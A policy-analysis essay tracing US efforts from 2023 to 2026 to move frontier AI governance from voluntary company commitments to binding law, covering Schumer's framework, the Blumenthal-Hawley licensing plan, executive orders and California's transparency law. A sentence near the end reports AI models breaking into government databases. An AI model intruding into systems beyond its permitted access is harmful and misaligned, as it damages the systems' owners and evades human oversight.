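On 21 June Schumer announced the SAFE Innovation framework. It had five aims: security, accountability, protecting democratic "foundations", making AI systems explain their answers, and encouraging innovation, which he put first. He left several of the hardest points as questions, including how much the federal government should intervene and how to balance private AI systems against open ones. "In many ways, we're starting from scratch," he said in the speech, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He warned that success was not guaranteed. Good Morning America (2023) noted that the framework was "not legislative text".

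In the same speech, Schumer said companies might not adopt safeguards by themselves, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so", a point Prabhakar would also make in August. A month later he praised Biden for securing the commitments, but said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments* that Congress needed to pass legislation to build on them.

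In early June, Hawley was circulating a separate outline with five principles, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). In the House, Ted Lieu, Ken Buck, Anna Eshoo and five colleagues had introduced a bill to create a commission that would study how to regulate AI. The commission's 20 members would have had a year from their appointment to produce a final report. Even if both chambers had passed the bill immediately, the recommendations would have arrived in mid-2024 at the earliest, and Congress would then have had to pass another law to carry them out.

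Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a law firm's survey from three months after the commitments, counted more than 30 AI bills and nearly three dozen hearings that year. Some bills went further than the commitments on a particular subject. One would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements that used AI-generated content, and another would have made all generative AI systems label their output clearly and as permanently as feasible. But the firm found no finished bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models, secure them or report on them.

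Most of the AI bills that had cleared a committee by then were about the government's own use of the technology. Nancy Mace and Gerald Connolly, for example, had sponsored a bill to expand AI training for federal employees. Their committee passed it 39 to 2 in July 2023, but the full House had not yet voted on it.

When the companies came to the White House on 21 July 2023, nobody had yet given Congress a developed bill to regulate frontier models, so it had not refused to regulate them.

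Congress could also act on AI in some circumstances. In the same month as the commitments, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to make investors notify the Treasury about certain foreign investments in AI, computer chips and quantum computers. Senators attached the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes every year. The House left it out of its version, and in August Biden restricted some of these investments by executive order without waiting for the two chambers to agree.

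Supporters of a reporting duty for AI developers could have tried to pass it the same way. That would have been harder, because the investment measure was aimed largely at China, and the parties agree much more about China than about regulating American companies. But the vote is a reason to doubt that every AI bill had no chance of passing in July 2023.

### From the licensing framework to the Senate roadmap

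In early September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published the most demanding proposal of the period. Their framework would require a company developing a sophisticated general-purpose model to get a license from an independent oversight body. To get one, the company would have to test the model before release, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants. People harmed by AI could sue, and developers would have to disclose essential information about their training data.

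The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, although most of the July commitments exempted it. The framework also covered training data, which the commitments did not. If Congress had enacted the framework, the companies would have had duties on products they were already selling.

But this framework was also an outline. Blumenthal called it a "blueprint", said he had no pride of authorship, and hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The year ended without a licensing bill. A September 2024 copy of *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as proposed. After Biden left office, the two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems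 for testing before release and penalize those that refused, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

The licensing framework was not defeated in a vote, so it is hard to say who was responsible for its failure. One likely reason is that the people who wanted a law disagreed about what should be in it. Schumer held the first of his closed forums on 13 September 2023, and more than 60 senators came, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). An attendee told the Associated Press that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing that other companies favored. IBM had signed the voluntary commitments the day before the forum. Fortune (2023) reported that the same attendee noticed broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. That might have been a better starting point for a bill.

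Senators also disagreed about the process. They could not question the executives directly at the forum, which was part of Senate leader Schumer's main effort to write a law. Hawley, who had co-written the most detailed proposal, refused to attend, arguing that the executives should testify in public. Schumer was in no great hurry. "The EU went too fast, now they have to pull back," he said, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023). He expected the regular committees to write the bills after learning from the forums, as they had with the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidized chip factories.

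Republicans and Democrats voted Kevin McCarthy out as speaker on 3 October 2023, and the House could pass no legislation until it elected Mike Johnson on 25 October. On 17 October The Washington Times (2023) described the administration as pressing ahead of a Congress "preoccupied with leadership battles". The vacancy does little to explain why Congress passed no AI law, although it was the most vivid example of congressional dysfunction in the period. It lasted three weeks, the House had no frontier model bill ready for a vote, and the companies had made their commitments more than two months before it began.

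The Senate kept working on AI during those weeks, and by the start of November Schumer had gone from holding one forum a month to two in a day. At the end of October, The Washington Times (2023) called AI one of the few subjects that had so far escaped partisan gridlock, though Schumer thought the Senate was still months away from taking up a bill. He wanted lawmakers to deal first with AI's effects on elections.

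In May 2024, eleven months after Schumer's speech, the group of four released a "roadmap" for AI legislation, but the committees still had to write and pass the bills. Schumer called the committee chairs together and urged them to send the full Senate bills on subjects such as bias, deepfakes, access to AI and protecting workers, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. The Rules Committee had just approved three bills on AI in elections, but most of its Republicans opposed two of them. The Hill's *Schumer urges committee chairs to advance AI bills* noted that Congress had not yet passed any bill specifically about AI.

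Those committee votes are better evidence of partisan gridlock than anything from 2023, because Republicans opposed actual bills on the subject Schumer had put first. The votes came ten months after the voluntary commitments. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law on frontier models.

The commitments do not seem to have caused the delay, although Axios had feared they might. Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing plan seven weeks after the July announcement, and Schumer kept saying that Congress had to pass a law. Axios' *Inside Schumer's workforce, high-impact AI forums* (2023) reported that the October order had sped up work on legislation. Some lawmakers may still have felt less urgency once the White House had acted, but none has said so publicly.

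### Whether the White House sent Congress a bill

There is no public record of the White House sending Congress a draft law on frontier models, though it called for legislation many times. On 21 July 2023, Biden said that managing AI's risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", and promised to work with both parties. But the only bill he described in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was one on personal data and advertising to children, which he was already requesting in April. He did not ask Congress for the power to require safety tests, although Zients told Axios the same day that the government needed new regulatory authority.

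Biden did much the same when he signed the October order, saying "We need Congress to act" and again listing measures on data and children (*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). He also thanked Schumer for having "developed legislation", though Schumer had held only two of his forums by then. In the order, he urged Congress to pass a data privacy law. Prabhakar had told lawmakers in September that the White House would work with them "as you consider legislation", according to The Washington Times (2023), but she made clear that the administration would go ahead with its own rules whatever Congress did.

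The best opportunity to hand over a draft was on 31 October 2023, when Schumer's group of four met Biden in the Oval Office. Buchanan, who was there, told the Washington AI Network the following June that such meetings "are not always bipartisan and collaborative" and that he had been impressed by how much this one was. Schumer said afterward that they had discussed working across party lines and increasing money for research. "You can't solve this problem without legislation," he told reporters. Neither man mentioned a draft from the White House.

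Buchanan, asked what had happened since, said that Congress had "had a lot to deal with". He cited aid to Ukraine, choosing a speaker and funding the government, and added that 2024 was an election year. "At some point we are going to need Congress," he said, but he was content to "let Congress work out the details". The fight over the speaker had ended six days before the Oval Office meeting, so it can't have used up the good will from that day. Ukraine and the budget did occupy Congress well into 2024. Buchanan described a crowded schedule and gave no example of Congress rejecting an AI measure that Biden wanted.

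Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo put the responsibility on Congress more directly. In May 2024, NPR asked her whether the AI Safety Institute, part of her department, could stop companies from doing things that experts considered harmful. "Ultimately, Congress needs to act," she replied in the interview, which Boise State Public Radio published as *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"*. She said her department was working on the science and setting standards, but any fines or criminal penalties would require Congress.

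She was right that the institute had no enforcement powers. Her department could already punish companies that broke export controls, so she presumably meant penalties for ignoring safety standards. Her answer is good evidence that the administration wanted people to see the voluntary system as incomplete. It is weaker evidence of the administration's thinking in July 2023, because a reporter had just pressed her on why the institute could not enforce anything, and blaming Congress was an easy reply. She did not describe a bill that would have created the penalties.

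The White House may have had a good reason not to write a bill. Schumer was trying to keep Republicans on board, and a bill with Biden's name on it, going into an election year, might have driven them away. Presidents also commonly leave drafting to their allies in Congress. Trump's White House sent a four-page list of priorities when it made recommendations on AI law in March 2026, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). Republicans controlled both chambers by then, and the reporters still thought passing anything like it would be incredibly hard, because disagreements about AI did not follow party lines. Biden's officials may also have helped congressional staff in private, which would leave little trace.

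But an administration can be specific without writing a whole bill. Biden told Congress which kinds of advertising he wanted to ban. He could have added a sentence asking for the authority to make developers test their models, but he apparently didn't in July or October.

Ami Fields-Meyer, a former Biden adviser who helped write both the AI Bill of Rights and the October order, has suggested that there was too little public pressure behind the work. In The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, he recalls that White House staff were trying to solve AI's problems "without a real mandate from the public", since most Americans did not yet know much about the technology. He was writing to persuade Democrats to campaign against large technology companies, so he had a reason to contrast the public's quiet in 2023 with its anger in 2026. If he is right, pushing for an AI law in 2023 would have taken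 political effort and won Biden few votes.

### Whether officials expected Congress to fail

A few days after the announcement, Emily Bender told Tech Brew she could imagine that the White House felt "stymied by the split Congress" and unable to do much regulating directly. She said officials wanted to "look like they're doing something", but the agreement had no teeth. Bender was guessing from outside, as her wording acknowledges. Her guess about Congress is plausible after what happened to the privacy bill. Her guess about appearances looks less fair, because officials were already preparing the October order, which imposed a duty on some of the same companies. They may well have wanted attention too, since they brought seven technology executives to the White House to announce promises the companies could have published online.

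*The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a CSIS analysis of the October order, attributes Biden's reliance on executive powers to Congress's inability to agree on legislation. That is a reasonable description of his presidency, but it makes the order sound like a response to a failure that had already happened. Officials were planning executive orders by 20 June 2023, the day before Schumer announced his framework.

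None of the officials quoted here said that the administration turned to the companies because a bill had no chance of passing, and the explanation would be stronger if one had. They described the companies' promises as a first step and legislation as a later one.

Gridlock is a weak explanation for the choice of voluntary commitments, even if officials fully expected it. Suppose Democrats had kept the House in 2022 and both parties had badly wanted an AI law. ChatGPT was less than eight months old when the companies signed, and Congress would still have had to decide which models to cover, whether to create an agency and what to do about state laws. The experience with privacy suggests that those arguments would have taken more than one summer. The White House would very probably have asked for promises anyway, because companies could make them by July, before Congress could pass a law.

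The expectation of gridlock in Congress could better explain why White House officials did not do more to replace the voluntary commitments with a law. An official who thinks a bill will fail has little reason to spend months writing one, and without a detailed request from the president, senators had to start from general principles. Expecting gridlock may therefore have helped cause it. This is only an inference from what the White House left undone, but it fits the record better than the idea that Congress turned the president down.

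## Whether the commitments were meant to lead to binding rules, and what followed

The White House repeatedly said that AI needed new laws, but it apparently never told Congress what a law on frontier models should contain. That leaves some doubt about whether officials really wanted the commitments to become binding rules. The White House was definite in its first written statement on the subject, the introduction to the July text. It called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

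### What officials said in 2023

The July text also says that the companies intended the promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This clause implies that its drafters had at least considered that regulations might follow. It suited both sides, because the companies would not have to follow both a promise and a slightly different rule on the same subject, and the White House could present the promises as protection until a rule took effect.

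The clause gives no date and does not specify who decides whether a new regulation deals with "substantially the same issues". If no regulation arrives, the commitments continue indefinitely, but only as statements of intent, which a company can change.

On the day of the announcement, Zients told NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments. He also said "we do need legislation" and called the promises "a good start, but it's just a start", according to the story Michigan Public carried. The reporter noted that there was no exact plan for enforcing them. Zients didn't name any of the levers. The most likely one was the FTC's power to sue over deceptive claims, which would be an indirect way to make a company test whether its models could help someone develop biological weapons.

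When eight more companies signed in September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". This was vaguer than the July wording, because government action can also mean guidance or a hiring drive, neither of which binds a company. Officials did name two actions they had in mind, an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order came seven weeks later and included a binding reporting requirement, but Congress never passed the legislation.

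Outside analysts took the talk of binding rules seriously, but some doubted it. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". His colleague Michael Depp observed that the administration had been very active on AI but had mostly produced nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and he thought doing more would take an act of Congress. In *Biden Enlists Tech Titans in AI Safety Push*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins said the budget office's coming guidance might let federal agencies police how companies design AI.

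Officials had an obvious motive for calling the July agreement a first step toward rules, because nobody could enforce it and this was the easiest answer to reporters who asked about that. The reporting requirement they imposed in October is more convincing evidence that they intended binding rules. It annoyed Republicans and risked a lawsuit, and an administration that wanted only good publicity from the July ceremony could have left it out.

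### How Buchanan described the policy later

By the end of Biden's term, Buchanan was giving a very different impression. At CSIS in December 2024, he spoke of "a light touch" and "no AI regulation", and he included even the October order in that description. He argued that safety helps a technology develop faster. Early railroads had many accidents, he said, until the companies and the government worked out safety standards together, and then trains ran faster as well as more safely.

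In 1893, after years in which many railroad companies had not installed air brakes and automatic couplers, Congress made both compulsory. Railroads are therefore an odd example of light-touch regulation. If AI follows the same course, it will eventually be subject to a binding rule.

"No AI regulation" was also not quite accurate, because the Commerce Department's survey of AI developers was compulsory. Buchanan may have meant that Commerce had not finished the regulation it proposed in September 2024. His audience knew that Trump had promised to revoke the order. When his host asked which parts the new team should keep, he replied that most of the ideas were "not particularly partisan" and that he expected far more continuity than change.

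On the day Biden signed the October order, the G7 group of rich democracies released a code of conduct for AI developers. Buchanan said the code was "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments our companies made to us" in July and was "totally non-regulatory". The White House had promised in July to work with allies on an international code, so this part of the plan succeeded, though the new code was also voluntary.

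In March 2025, when Buchanan no longer had to defend the administration's policy, Ezra Klein pressed him on the same subject. Klein said that, from what he had heard, the administration had done very little to hold AI back. He said everything was voluntary and the government had asked companies only to share safety data. He asked why nobody seemed to know what to do about the technology if it was as important as Buchanan believed.

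Buchanan answered that people should show some "intellectual humility". He saw no contradiction between expecting a transformative technology soon and lacking a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He considered the chip controls a special case because they were clearly useful and the government could impose them early to buy time. Otherwise, he said, the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office. It had set up institutions such as the AI Safety Institute so that the next team could decide how much to regulate.

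This still makes the commitments a step toward a later decision about whether to have rules, whereas the July text had promised the rules themselves. Buchanan, who came from national security work, may have been more cautious than Zients. The administration may also have become more cautious as it learned how hard testing was.

Commerce published the proposed reporting rule eight weeks before the 2024 election, when officials could easily have let the matter drop. This counts against the idea that the administration had planned a light touch all along. It wanted at least one binding rule, on disclosure, and kept working on it, but there is little sign that it had decided on anything stricter.

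### What became binding, and for how long

When Trump revoked the October order on 20 January 2025, the federal reporting duty had lasted 360 days, counting from Commerce's survey. The Defense Production Act is still law, but Trump could end its use on AI developers without Congress. Zients had wanted Congress to "hardwire" the administration's measures for this reason.

The commitments were to last until federal rules covering the same issues came into force. Commerce never issued its regulation, so no such rule had taken effect and the commitments continued after the revocation. Companies that had signed in 2023 no longer had to send their safety tests to the government, but were still promising to publish them.

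The AI Safety Institute's testing also continued, perhaps because nobody had to take part. Buchanan told CSIS that companies worked with the institute on a "100 percent voluntary basis" and that there was "no binding anything" from it. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda of understanding and given the institute access to models before release. The institute had examined one OpenAI system that came out only days before Buchanan spoke. He thought the companies had signed because the institute's staff impressed them. The staff included Paul Christiano, an inventor of some widely used AI training methods.

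These agreements gave the government access that the July commitments had not, and they survived the change of president. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier developers for testing before release, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Buchanan had predicted continuity, and the voluntary testing did continue, but the mandatory reports ended. A president who disliked regulation had a reason to end the reports but little reason to turn away companies offering their models for inspection.

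Some states wrote similar commitments into law. On 29 September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold Biden had used, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December.

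California's approach resembles the voluntary one in that a company still writes its own framework, just as the July text left the design of tests to the companies. But California can punish a company that ignores its framework. The state could do this without a testing laboratory of its own, which is further evidence that a government doesn't need much technical expertise to require disclosure.

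An earlier California law, from 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers of origin in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for checking them. Like the July commitment, it does not cover text. Legislators later delayed its start to August 2026.

The table compares the July commitments with the binding rules that followed.

| July 2023 commitment | Federal requirement on developers | California requirement |
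|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Reports of test results, until January 2025 | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risks, and follow it |
| Sharing information | The same reports, to the government only | Report serious safety incidents to the state |
| Protecting weights | Reports on security, until January 2025; export controls on some weights, dropped in May 2025 | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights, and follow it |
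| Bounties | None | None |
| Markers of origin | None | Hidden markers and a free checking tool |
| Public reports | None | A report with each new frontier model |
| Research on social risks | None | None |
| Large social problems | None | None |

The 2023 commitments led toward binding rules in California, though it's hard to say how much they caused. The idea of a published safety framework comes more from promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. With both sets of promises, legislators could write into law what the leading companies already claimed to do, which is much easier than inventing a requirement.

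Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in 2026 plaintiffs cited the California law in a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He also noted that most state legislation covered narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

### Promises again in 2026

The federal government took up frontier models again in spring 2026. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order in the Oval Office on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, with some of the executives already flying to Washington.

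Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a leaked draft of the order. Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then let officials and "trusted partners" examine the model for up to 90 days before release, so that they could find and fix security flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) would lead a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough to qualify. The drafters wrote that nothing in that section of the draft authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

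Trump postponed the order despite that disclaimer. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, phoned him that morning and "derailed it", in one official's words. Sacks reportedly told him that parts of the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Sacks is the only caller Frazier and Rozenshtein name. Trump explained that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", while another source thought that he "just hates regulation".

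On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, under which developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Some senators wanted more. Hawley said his bill with Blumenthal would make reporting and monitoring mandatory, and Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

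Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", treats the result as licensing in practice, although the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

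Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, had foreseen something like this. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote him describing the alternative to a formal process as "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials getting access to models through back channels on terms that changed from case to case. The legal tool had also been suggested before, by Tim Fist of CNAS, who raised export controls on frontier models in his July 2023 comments on Biden's commitments.

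By September the companies were asking for rules again. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's increasingly urgent warnings meeting "political intransigence in Washington". Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election.

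Their article appeared on 29 September, the day Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. All the signatories except xAI had also signed Biden's commitments.

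The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behavior, prevent the models from hacking into other systems, and have outsiders evaluate them. A committee of each company's board would review reports on how well the controls worked. The White House announced no means of enforcement, Duball wrote, though Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

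In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the joint commitment as a path to an industry standard, though he thought it left some questions unanswered. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies could still decide how much oversight they would have. Critics had made the same complaint in 2023.

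The two agreements differ most in what they promise about law. Biden's White House wrote in 2023 that AI "will require" new laws, while the 2026 text says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even so, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", almost exactly what Zients had said more than three years earlier.

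While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a binding version. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, objected.

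Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He said he wanted a role for "independent judges" and that any federal standard also had to deal with the growing number of state laws. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing for some of the largest stock market launches in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

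### What the comparison suggests about 2023

In 2023 the administration had very few people who could test a frontier model. By September 2026 the Commerce Department had a testing center with agreements in place, and the NSA had a role in classified tests. The government still relied on voluntary commitments, so a shortage of testers can't be the only reason it had no binding rules.

The shortage persisted, though. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the center had the resources to review every model in a 90-day window, citing Neil Chilson's point that companies had recently released six models in three months. Trump also used complexity as an excuse. He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although his own Commerce Department had arranged to do that.

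The export control law that Trump's officials used against Anthropic was already in force when Biden's officials were asking companies for promises. Biden's officials could have tried to use it to stop a particular model in the summer of 2023, which weakens the argument that the government lacked the authority to act then.

Export controls would not have let the Biden administration require safety tests and public reports from every company, which would take a statute like Warner's. But a government that can force a company to withdraw its best product can ask for a lot in return for letting it back. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 was nominally voluntary, but its executives very likely considered what had happened to Anthropic. No one has reported that Biden's officials threatened anything similar in 2023, so the commitments companies made then were probably more voluntary than some of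 those they made under Trump.

If anyone in the White House privately predicted in May 2023 that Congress would not pass an AI law soon, the prediction was correct. More than three years after the July announcement, Congress still had not passed a law requiring developers to test their models, though by then it had detailed bills to consider. Cruz's point about state laws was familiar, since a dispute over state law had helped defeat the privacy bill in 2022.

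Trump was partly responsible for the gridlock in 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to his opposition to regulation. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate" but did not commit to a bill. If Trump had demanded one, some of those Republicans would probably have found it easier to agree. This suggests that what a president asks for affects how gridlocked Congress is, and Biden asked for very little on frontier models. It doesn't show that he could have gotten a law in 2023, when his party had lost the House. Cruz's objection doesn't show how many senators would have supported Warner's bill, because the bill never came to a vote that day.

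Speed was the best reason for starting with voluntary commitments in 2023, but it doesn't explain why the government was still starting with them in 2026. By then ChatGPT was nearly four years old, and federal officials had had time to write, propose and finish several regulations. Officials' concern about speed had also changed. Zients wanted the government to keep up with the companies, whereas Sacks worried that the government would slow them down, and the review period in Trump's order fell from 90 days to 30.

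The evidence on what the companies wanted is as mixed as it was in 2023. Sacks spoke for some people in the industry when he helped stop the May order. Yet executives from the companies it would have affected most were on their way to the signing, so they probably didn't hate the order. In September, industry leaders publicly asked for regulation and then signed an agreement that included none, much as Altman had done in 2023. Such requests may be insincere, or the companies may have meant them and Trump turned them down. They could have refused to sign anything weaker than a law, but that would have annoyed a president whose officials had just taken two models off the market.

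The companies did not need to push hard for voluntary commitments in 2026, because the White House already preferred them. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Biden had imposed a reporting duty, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. If Trump accepted voluntary commitments when he had more testers, a friendlier Congress and a proven way to compel companies, the simplest explanation is that he wanted them. The main reason to be careful in comparing the two administrations is that Trump's preference explains little about why Biden, who claimed to want something stronger, also accepted voluntary commitments.

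Reports of AI models breaking into government databases were also becoming common by September 2026, so the pressure to regulate was much greater than in 2023, when officials were mostly worried about what the next models might do. Opinion on the right was divided. Days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement urged Trump to make testing mandatory, and Hawley called for the same in *The Washington Post* on the day of the accord.

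The comparison is more useful as evidence against the assumption, in the official account of 2023, that promises would give way to rules once the government had the experts and the time. By 2026 the government had more of both, but Biden's effort to move from voluntary commitments to rules had produced only one binding federal duty on AI developers before it ended. Completing the rules also required enough support from within the White House.
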